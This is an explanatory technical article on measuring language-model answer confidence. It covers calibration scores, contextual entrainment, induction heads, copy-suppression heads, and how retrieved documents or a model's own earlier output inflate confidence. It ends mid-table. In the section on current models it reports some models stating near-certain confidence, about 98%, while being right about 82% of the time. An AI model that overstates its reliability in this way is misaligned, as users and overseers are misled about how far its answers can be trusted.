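# Telling real answer confidence from confidence inflated by copying, self-correction and leaked answers in sequence models

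## What a model's probability for an answer measures

A language model is a computer program that reads a passage and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A chatbot writes its reply by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Because the probabilities exist for every reply, engineers also use them to estimate whether the reply is right. For example, a medical or legal service might show an answer when its probability is above 0.9 and otherwise pass the question to a person.

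Using a model's probability for an answer as a measure of its confidence assumes that a high probability reflects knowledge, meaning that the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) are enough to produce the right answer. But if the answer is already in the text the model is reading, the model can repeat it without that knowledge and give it just as high a probability. The answer may be there because a search tool retrieved it, a user suggested it or the model wrote it a moment ago.

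### From tokens to answers

The last layer of the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest changes in them have large effects. For example, adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against each of the others by about 7.4.

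Most answers take more than one token. The model scores each token given everything before it, and the product of these scores is the answer probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the formula in compact form. Written out for an input $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

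The first factor depends only on the input, and each later factor also depends on the answer's earlier tokens. The context is all the text before the token being scored, including the question, any instructions and documents, and whatever the model has written so far.

The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, even if the model is equally certain of every token. If every token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.12. The usual fix is to take the $T$-th root, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which gives 0.9 in both cases. But this can hide uncertainty about the token that matters. If a sentence has nineteen filler tokens with probability 0.99 each and one token that carries the fact with probability 0.2, the product is 0.17, but the length-normalised score is 0.91. Some methods therefore give more weight to the tokens that matter for the answer. *Uncertainty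 Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes several.

The harder difficulty is that a model's probability for an answer is split among different wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the model would give Paris 0.95 in total, but no single string more than 0.5. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of phrasing a claim rather than the claim itself. One could add up the probabilities of the paraphrases, but nobody can list them all for a complex claim. Multiple-choice tests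 avoid the problem by having the model answer with a letter, so that each option is one token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found good calibration in that format and poorer calibration when the model had to write the options out.

### Four ways of reading confidence

In this literature, confidence means any number taken from a model as its chance of being right. The probability the model assigns to its answer is the most direct such number, but it also depends on the answer's length and wording, and many commercial services do not release the token probabilities needed to compute it.

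Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability it gave to "(A)" as P(True). This works however the answer is worded, because the probability is for the verdict. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5, even for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Worked examples improved the calibration a good deal. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

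A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 to do this on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated percentages had a mean squared error of 0.22, against 0.37 for the length-normalised answer probability. One would expect this if the model's probability is split among all the valid primes. On multiplication and division problems with a single right answer, the answer probability did better, with an error of 0.104 against 0.155 for the stated percentage. Current chat models can state a percentage when asked, without special training.

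The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses give Paris as the answer, in any wording, the confidence is 0.7. This estimates the total probability of an answer's paraphrases without listing them, but it requires 50 runs per question.

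The four readings can differ widely for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, about every option of each multiple-choice question in turn. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 for P(True) and 0.41 for stated percentages. The readings also differ in what the context must contain. P(True) and a percentage stated after the answer can be measured only once the answer is in the context. Both can therefore be affected by ownership bias, which is higher confidence in an answer presented as the model's own than in the same answer presented as someone else's.

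### Calibration and the scores that measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

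$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is the calculation for ten invented answers, five of them right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.22. The result depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

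The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.278. Most of that comes from the two wrong answers given a probability of 0.9, which contribute 0.81 each before averaging. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

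AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten answers form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and these pairs score 16 in total, so the AUROC is 16/25, or 0.64.

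A change that improves one of these scores can worsen another. If we replace all ten confidences in the table with 0.5, the ECE drops to zero because accuracy is also 0.5, and the Brier score improves slightly, to 0.25. But the AUROC falls to 0.5, because the confidences no longer carry any information about which answers to trust. If we instead add 0.1 to each of the original confidences, the ECE rises from 0.22 to 0.32, but the AUROC doesn't change because the ranking is the same.

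AUROC is still useful when the absolute probabilities are doubtful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give each a probability of success. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, so they carried some information about which conjectures the model would settle, even though it had already screened them for tractability.

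### How well calibrated current models are

The meaning of a model's probability for an answer depends heavily on how the model was trained. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used answer probabilities to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.06 as a base model to 0.11 as a chat model, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B went from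 0.06 to 0.42. The Gemma chat model was right 58% of the time, so an ECE of 0.42 is about what it would get if it gave a probability near 1 to every answer it chose.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among samples and found the same split in more than 650 evaluations. Base models answering directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. They explain this by the training loss. If a base model is 70% confident on a class of questions where it is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower the loss. Ordinary pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can in effect predict which answer it is about to give. Reinforcement learning on a reward does not push models towards calibration in this way. It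 is a theorem that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvements remain, but the claim that pretraining finds them is an assumption with experimental support.

Miscalibration in a model trained with human feedback is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues removed most of it on three tests by dividing one such model's logits by 2.5. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single divisor could fix.

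The evidence on leading commercial models is mostly about the confidence they state as a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished four-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for nearly all its answers, averaging about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to its own accuracy. Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent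 model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Not knowing, and having several good answers

A model may give an answer low probability because it lacks knowledge or because several answers are correct. Suppose a model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" gives Canberra 0.5 and Sydney 0.5. Only one answer is right, and the model lacks the knowledge to pick it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would remove. If the model is asked to "Name a city in Australia" and gives ten cities 0.1 each, the uncertainty is aleatoric. All ten answers are correct, so more knowledge would not, and should not, concentrate the probability on one.

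Kang and colleagues set out in full the standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It starts with many models that all fit the training data well and measures the spread of each one's predictions by its entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when a single outcome has all the probability. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part. Any extra entropy in their pooled predictions is the epistemic part, since it comes from disagreement among the models. If half of them give Canberra all the probability and half give it all to Sydney, each has zero entropy and the pool has one bit, all of it epistemic. If they all spread their probability over the same ten cities in the same way, pooling adds no entropy. For a large language model this is mostly a thought experiment, because nobody can train hundreds of them to compare.

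A single prompt can involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) gives the example "Tell me about digit 5641 of π". The reply "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model has not learned the digit, or because "Sure, it's an odd number" would have been an equally good way to begin. We cannot distinguish these causes from the probability alone.

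Calibration does not show whether a model's probability reflects real randomness or the model's own ignorance. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A predictor that gives heads a 50% probability may be predicting a fair coin, or it may be predicting coins with opposite biases that it cannot tell apart, so that 50% is right on average but wrong for every coin. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Their remedy is pair prediction, which trains a model to predict two independent responses to the same question, the second after being given the first.

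### The same answer with and without the context

A model gives an answer probability $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$ when it sees only the question, and $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, context})$ when it also sees other text. The first comes closer to measuring the knowledge stored in the weights. The second also depends on the other text, and it can be near 1 for an answer the model would almost never give from the question alone.

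A model's confidence in an answer should often depend on the text it is given. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate, before answering, the chance that it would answer correctly. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it estimated 18%. When they placed an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. The rise was justified because the article is accurate and contains the answer, even though the model's weights had not changed.

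A model can also favour an answer without evidence for it. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) describes a dialogue in which a Llama 2 chat model didn't have enough relevant knowledge but still clearly favoured one token for the name of a medicine. The name was "Glucomannan", which the model had generated earlier in the conversation.

A probability of this kind can be accurate as a prediction of the text but misleading as a measure of whether the answer is true. Suppose 100 documents each state the date of a battle and later begin to state it again. In 95 of them the second date repeats the first, and in 30 of the 100 the first date is wrong. A model that gives the repeated date a probability of 0.95 every time is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of the next token, but that date is true only 70% of the time. The probability would be 0.95 even if all the first dates were wrong,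 because it reflects only how often the date is repeated.

This kind of excess confidence arises in three ways. In copying, tokens that have appeared in the context become more probable whether or not they are relevant, an effect called contextual entrainment. In answer leakage, a document, hint or worked example in the prompt contains the answer or a cue to it. In self-correction, a model revises its first attempt and scores the revision with that attempt still in the context.

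Memorised test answers are also often called "leakage", but they are a separate problem. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, the answers may be stored in the model's weights, which raises $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$ itself. Deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove this effect, but using questions the model cannot have seen in training avoids it. For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote their 200 questions by hand and keep them private.

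## How attention raises the probability of tokens already in the text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the context and update these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the only step that moves information between token positions, so any copying from the context has to go through it. Each attention layer has several heads. For the current position, a head gives every position so far a weight based on how well the vector there matches the current vector, then adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the current vector. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits.

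If "Canberra" appears earlier in the context, an attention head can make it more probable as the next token. The head does this by giving that position most of its weight and adding a vector that the unembedding matrix converts into a high score for "Canberra". This step includes no check on whether the earlier sentence was true.

### Induction heads

The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 transformers. If token B came right after token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more probable when A appears again. For example, once a report has mentioned "Dr Okafor", the next "Dr" makes "Okafor" likely. Taking each word as one token, the mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

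1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector for "Okafor" now also records that the previous token was "Dr".
2. At the second "Dr", the induction head matches the current token against these records. The position of "Okafor" fits, so it gets most of the attention weight.
3. The induction head adds information about "Okafor" to the current vector, which raises the logit of "Okafor".

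Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's logit. The model can't have stored a random sequence in its weights, so it must be getting the continuation from the context. The rule, which is to predict B after A if B followed A earlier, works for any tokens A and B, including the words of a false statement.

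This kind of copying usually improves predictions, because real text repeats names and phrases. Induction heads form during a short period early in training. Most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to predict better when it has more preceding text, appears in the same period. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction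 heads take longer to form when the training contexts are longer.

### Contextual entrainment

An induction head needs a repeated prefix, such as the second "Dr", but contextual entrainment does not. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, introduced the term. Their prompts placed a short context before a question about a simple fact, and they recorded how the logit and probability of a token from the context changed. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", where the right answer is "orange", the contexts looked like this:

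| Context type | Text before the question | Token from the context |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The experiment used GPT-2 XL, two Llama 2 models and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The token from the context became more probable in every model and with every type of context, including a single random word. Without the context, these tokens typically had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Adding the context could multiply the probability by 10 to 100.

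Such an increase rarely displaces a right answer that already has a high probability. On questions about capital cities, related contexts moved the distracting token from an average rank of about 1,757 in Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary to about 38, but the right answer stayed first. The risk is greater when the model spreads its probability across several answers. If, for example, the context multiplies a wrong token's odds by 20, a token with a starting probability of 0.001 rises only to about 0.02, but one that starts at 0.05 rises to about 0.51 and becomes the most probable answer.

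False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about which continent Greece is in, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". The false statement was about Japan, so it did not contradict the right answer about Greece. Entrainment therefore doesn't require relevant context, but its size still depends on the content of the context.

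Irrelevant and random contexts also slightly lowered the right answer's logit in every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Related contexts sometimes helped by clarifying an ambiguous question. Given only "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, it favoured "Spanish". The rise in the probability of "Spanish" was justified, even though the context didn't mention Argentina.

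To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They used gradient descent to search for a small set of heads whose removal most widened the gap between the logits of the right answer and the distracting token. They ran a separate search for each type of fact, or relation, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour, and the resulting sets had 30 to 110 heads, about 3% to 10% of the total.

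For capital cities, switching off 36 heads nearly eliminated the effect. The context raised the distracting token's average logit from 8.75 to 12.99 in the original model, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with the heads off. Accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by at most about 3 percentage points. However, switching off the heads overcorrected, since the right answer then led the distracting token by 13.2 logits with the context present, compared with 10.8 in the original model without any context. The altered model is therefore not equivalent to the original model reading only the question. The sets of heads also differed between relations, so no single set worked for every question.

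### Entrainment in larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with model size. They used seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. Their counterfactual contexts gave a false answer to the question itself, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. They fitted the increase in the distracting token's logit, $E$, to a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

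$$E(N) = a \cdot N^b$$

A negative exponent $b$ means larger models are less affected. The exponent was −0.33 for counterfactual contexts and −0.14 for related ones, but +0.09 for irrelevant contexts and +0.22 for random ones. In a model ten times larger, the fitted increase from a counterfactual context would be about half as big, and the increase from a random word about 1.6 times as big.

The false answer's logit rose by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, while a random word's logit rose by 0.82 and 1.97. Even in the largest model, the rise of 2.30 multiplies the false answer's odds by 10 against any token whose logit stays the same. Both effects changed with model size in the same directions in a second family, Pythia. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned,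 and that a random word makes no claim to filter out. They measured only the models' outputs, so they did not test whether separate parts of the network do the copying and the filtering.

Answers usually contain more than one token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, therefore measured the effect on whole sentences. Their measure takes a sentence $c$ and a question $q$, and compares the mean log-probability of the tokens in $c$ with and without $c$ in the context:

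$$\mathcal{E}(c \mid c,q) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\log p(c_i \mid c,q,c_{<i}) - \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\log p(c_i \mid q,c_{<i})$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, $c_i$ is its $i$-th token and $c_{<i}$ are the tokens before that one. Both terms score the sentence as the model's reply, but the model is given the sentence and the question in the first term and only the question in the second. For example, the sentence might be "Paris is part of France" and the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" A positive value means that having the sentence in the context makes the model more likely to repeat it. Some corrections for inflated confidence similarly compare scores with and without the context.

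Liu and Chu tested 26 open models from seven families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on simple facts and on opinion statements based on the World Values Survey. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average entrainment on facts was 2.02, which multiplies each token's probability by about 7.5. A seven-token sentence would become about 1.4 million times as probable. Induction heads probably account for part of this increase, because once the model has repeated the first few words of the sentence, an induction head can copy the rest.

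Sentence-level entrainment generally decreased with model size. On opinion statements, it fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, to 3.35 in the 32-billion version, a small decrease for a model more than fifty times larger. For false statements about the subject of the question, entrainment rose slightly with size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found that the effect of false answers fell steeply. The two studies used different models and different measures. The sentence-level measure is also limited because a log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a sentence that is already fairly probable has less room to gain. A larger model may give a false statement a lower probability at the start, leaving it more room to gain, so we cannot tell from this measure alone whether the tendency to copy has changed.

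Liu and Chu also tracked responses that were not in the context. They replaced the sentence being scored with another response $r$ and called the resulting difference distraction:

$$\mathcal{D}(r \mid c,q) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i=1}^{|r|}\log p(r_i \mid c,q,r_{<i}) - \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i=1}^{|r|}\log p(r_i \mid q,r_{<i})$$

Despite its name, a positive distraction value means that the context made the response more probable. Distraction increased with model size. When the context was a supportive opinion on one subject, the value for a supportive opinion on the subject of the question rose from 0.06 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.27 in the largest. For responses that neither appeared in the context nor matched the question, it rose from about 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu think larger models extract more of a context's topic and style, which makes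 similar responses more probable. If so, checking whether an answer appears word for word in the context would miss some of the context's influence.

The contexts also made the models less accurate. The six models answered 74% of the factual questions correctly without a context, 56% after a true statement about something else, and 47% after a false statement about the subject of the question. Instruction tuning reduced the loss of accuracy but had little effect on entrainment, the tendency to assign extra probability to text in the context. After a true but unrelated statement, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 34.7 percentage points of accuracy and had an entrainment of 2.11, while the instruction-tuned version lost 6.2 points and had an entrainment of 2.14.

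Liu and Chu searched for the heads involved and found that some recurred across relations. They collected the heads that the search had switched off for at least 8 of 16 relations, which were 2–4% of all heads in each model. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Change in accuracy without a context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – |
| Shared across relations | 1.11 | −2.3 points |
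| Chosen separately for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points |
| Random, same number as the shared heads | 2.01 | −4.1 points |

Switching off the shared heads also raised accuracy with a context present, from 60.7% to 64.5%. But the remaining entrainment of 1.11 still multiplies each token's probability by about 3, so the shared heads account for only part of the effect. The sets of heads chosen for each relation removed nearly all of it, but they lowered accuracy more, and using them requires knowing the type of question in advance.

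### How repetition feeds on itself

Each token a model writes joins the context, so the same copying mechanisms also act on the model's own output. As an invented example, suppose a phrase has a probability of 0.10 and each appearance adds 1 to its logit. Its probability would rise to 0.23 after one appearance, 0.45 after two, 0.69 after three and 0.86 after four. A modest effect can thus turn into a loop in which the model keeps repeating the phrase.

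Repetition raises a sentence's probability more when the sentence is probable to begin with. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found this in *Learning to Break the Loop* by dividing sentences into five groups by initial probability and feeding a model repeated copies of each sentence. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, tends to produce high-probability sentences, so it is prone to loops. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) measured the effect of repetition in model-generated text and found it strong under greedy decoding but weaker when the model drew its tokens at random.

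Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether all loops have the same cause. They had three Pythia models continue the first 50 characters of human-written sentences with greedy decoding. The 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into a loop on 82% of the 16,000 openings. Mahaut and Franzon called these loops natural repetition. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt containing only two copies of the repeated phrase, which induced the model to continue the pattern from examples. They could then compare two prompts that led to the same output.

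In both natural loops and loops induced by examples, the probability of the repeated tokens rose with each cycle and the entropy of the predictions fell. In natural loops, this probability was high from the first cycle. In induced loops, it started much lower and climbed steeply around the second repetition.

Natural loops also drew on small contributions from many attention heads, whereas in the induced loops a few heads contributed most of the effect and others increasingly favoured tokens that would break the loop. Two heads contributed to both kinds of loop, but in natural loops they reached full effect only after the text had repeated a couple of times. This suggests that natural loops can begin for other reasons and then also engage the copying heads.

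Random sampling did not reliably stop the repetition. Mahaut and Franzon used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. When the prompt contained few cycles and $p$ was below 0.5, nearly all outputs still repeated something, though often a different phrase. The more cycles the prompt contained, the harder it was to break the loop. Induced loops tended to keep repeating the original phrase, while natural loops switched to new ones. These results come from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and smaller models are more prone to loops.

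The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the output of a model that listens and talks at the same time. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it in the next 20 seconds.

If a long reply gives the same date four times, the fourth mention will tend to have a higher probability than the first, because attention raises the probability of tokens already in the text. The first mention is the better one to score, provided the date was not already in the prompt. When a search agent copies an answer from a web page, the answer is already in the context before the agent first states it, so even the first mention is affected. This is one source of copy inflation.

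### Parts of the network that restrain copying

By 2022, researchers had noticed that some attention heads lower the probability of the token that would continue a repeated pattern. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one of these heads in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of the network predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" because those layers are predicting that token, and it lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

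McDougall and colleagues checked this against the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text remained. The head also reduced the model's overconfidence, whereas most heads in GPT-2 Small increased it. McDougall and colleagues could not say whether training produced the head because it limits overconfidence or because it corrects crude copying by earlier layers.

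Suppression heads also complicate experiments that disable copying. When McDougall and colleagues disabled three heads that copy names, the suppression heads had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression partly made up for the missing copying. Two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the network's compensation in that task. Disabling a copying head can therefore understate its contribution in the intact network.

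*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes another restraint in the last layer, single units called entropy neurons. These neurons have almost no direct effect on the logits because they write to directions in the vector that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, but they still make the vector longer. The network then rescales the vector to a standard size before the unembedding, which shrinks the part that determines the logits. The logits move closer together, so the probabilities become more even while their order hardly changes. For instance, halving the logits 5, 3 and 1 reduces the top token's probability from 0.867 to 0.665 but leaves it first.

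Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which shift a model's predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. The model becomes less confident when its predictions move towards those frequencies.

Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons during copying by running GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. During the second copy, the model became much more confident, as expected from induction, and one entropy neuron became more active. When they held that neuron at its average level from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to a further 70%. Disabling induction heads reduced the neuron's activity, which suggests that these heads trigger it. In ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong, which Stolfo and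 colleagues describe as hedging. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons also affect which answer a model gives. Their prompts stated a falsehood and then began to repeat it, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", give "France" from its stored knowledge, or produce something else. They replaced the activity of 12 entropy neurons in Microsoft's Phi-1.5 with its average value.

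The neurons had a detectable but small effect. Among prompts where the model had answered from its own knowledge, 0.4% switched to the copied answer, compared with 0.2% when Tighidet and colleagues did the same to randomly chosen neurons. Among prompts where it had given neither the known answer nor the copied one, 2.5% switched to copying, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The highest rate of switching to copying they report for any model is 6.2%, in Llama 3 8B. The small effect fits the mechanism Stolfo and colleagues described, because a neuron that scales all the logits together can make a copied answer less confident without replacing it with a better one.

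## When documents, hints or examples contain the answer

Attention makes tokens in the context more probable whether or not the text is true. But much of the text that people and search tools give a model is true, so ignoring it would make the model's answers worse. To measure how much of a rise in confidence is inflation, we first need to know how much of the rise the text justifies. If we know how reliable the text is, we can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

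### How much a document should raise confidence

Suppose a question has ten possible answers and a model gives each a probability of 0.1. It then reads a document that names answer A. Documents of this kind name the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise name one of the nine wrong answers at random. If A is right, the document had a 0.7 chance of naming it. If some other answer is right, that chance was 0.3/9, or about 0.033. Bayes' rule combines these with the starting probabilities:

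$$P(A \mid \text{document}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.033} = 0.70$$

The calculation is easier to extend using odds. The document multiplies the odds of A by 0.7/0.033, or 21, raising them from 1:9 to 21:9, a probability of 0.7. A second copy of the document doesn't change the odds, because it names A whether A is right or wrong. A second document that reaches its answer independently multiplies the odds by 21 again, raising them to 49:1, a probability of 0.98. A model that gives A a probability of 0.98 after reading two copies is therefore overconfident by 0.28.

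How confident the model should be in answer A also depends on the probability it assigned to A beforehand. One document should raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.95, but the same document should raise a probability of 0.01 only to 0.175.

A document that repeats a common mistake deserves less trust than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose A is a popular misconception, and half of all mistaken documents name it. A document would then name A 15% of the time when another answer is right, and its support would raise the confidence in A from 0.1 to only 0.34.

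In practice, nobody knows the exact reliability of a web page. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose a weaker standard that gives only the direction in which uncertainty should move. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt.) They compare the model's answer before and after it reads a document:

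| The model's answer | The document | Uncertainty after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports it | Lower |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | Higher |
| Changes | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old one | Lower than for the old answer |
| Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Higher than for the old answer |
| Stays the same | Has nothing to do with the question | About the same |

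Soudani and colleagues found that the existing methods they tested satisfied only two of the five rules and broke the other three in most cases. They then used the rules to build a correction that satisfied more of them and improved AUROC. But the rules assume that the document is accurate. If the documents in the ten-answer example were right only 5% of the time, a document naming A should lower the confidence in A from 0.1 to 0.05.

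### Copies and partly independent sources

Two reports are often only partly independent, as when two newspapers interview the same witness. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a test of such cases where the right answer is known exactly. The model had to estimate the probability that a hidden value was 1 rather than 0. It read six reports, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated this accuracy, the starting probability and the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source.

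The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column gives the weight that best fits the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic.

| Correlation | Exact value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
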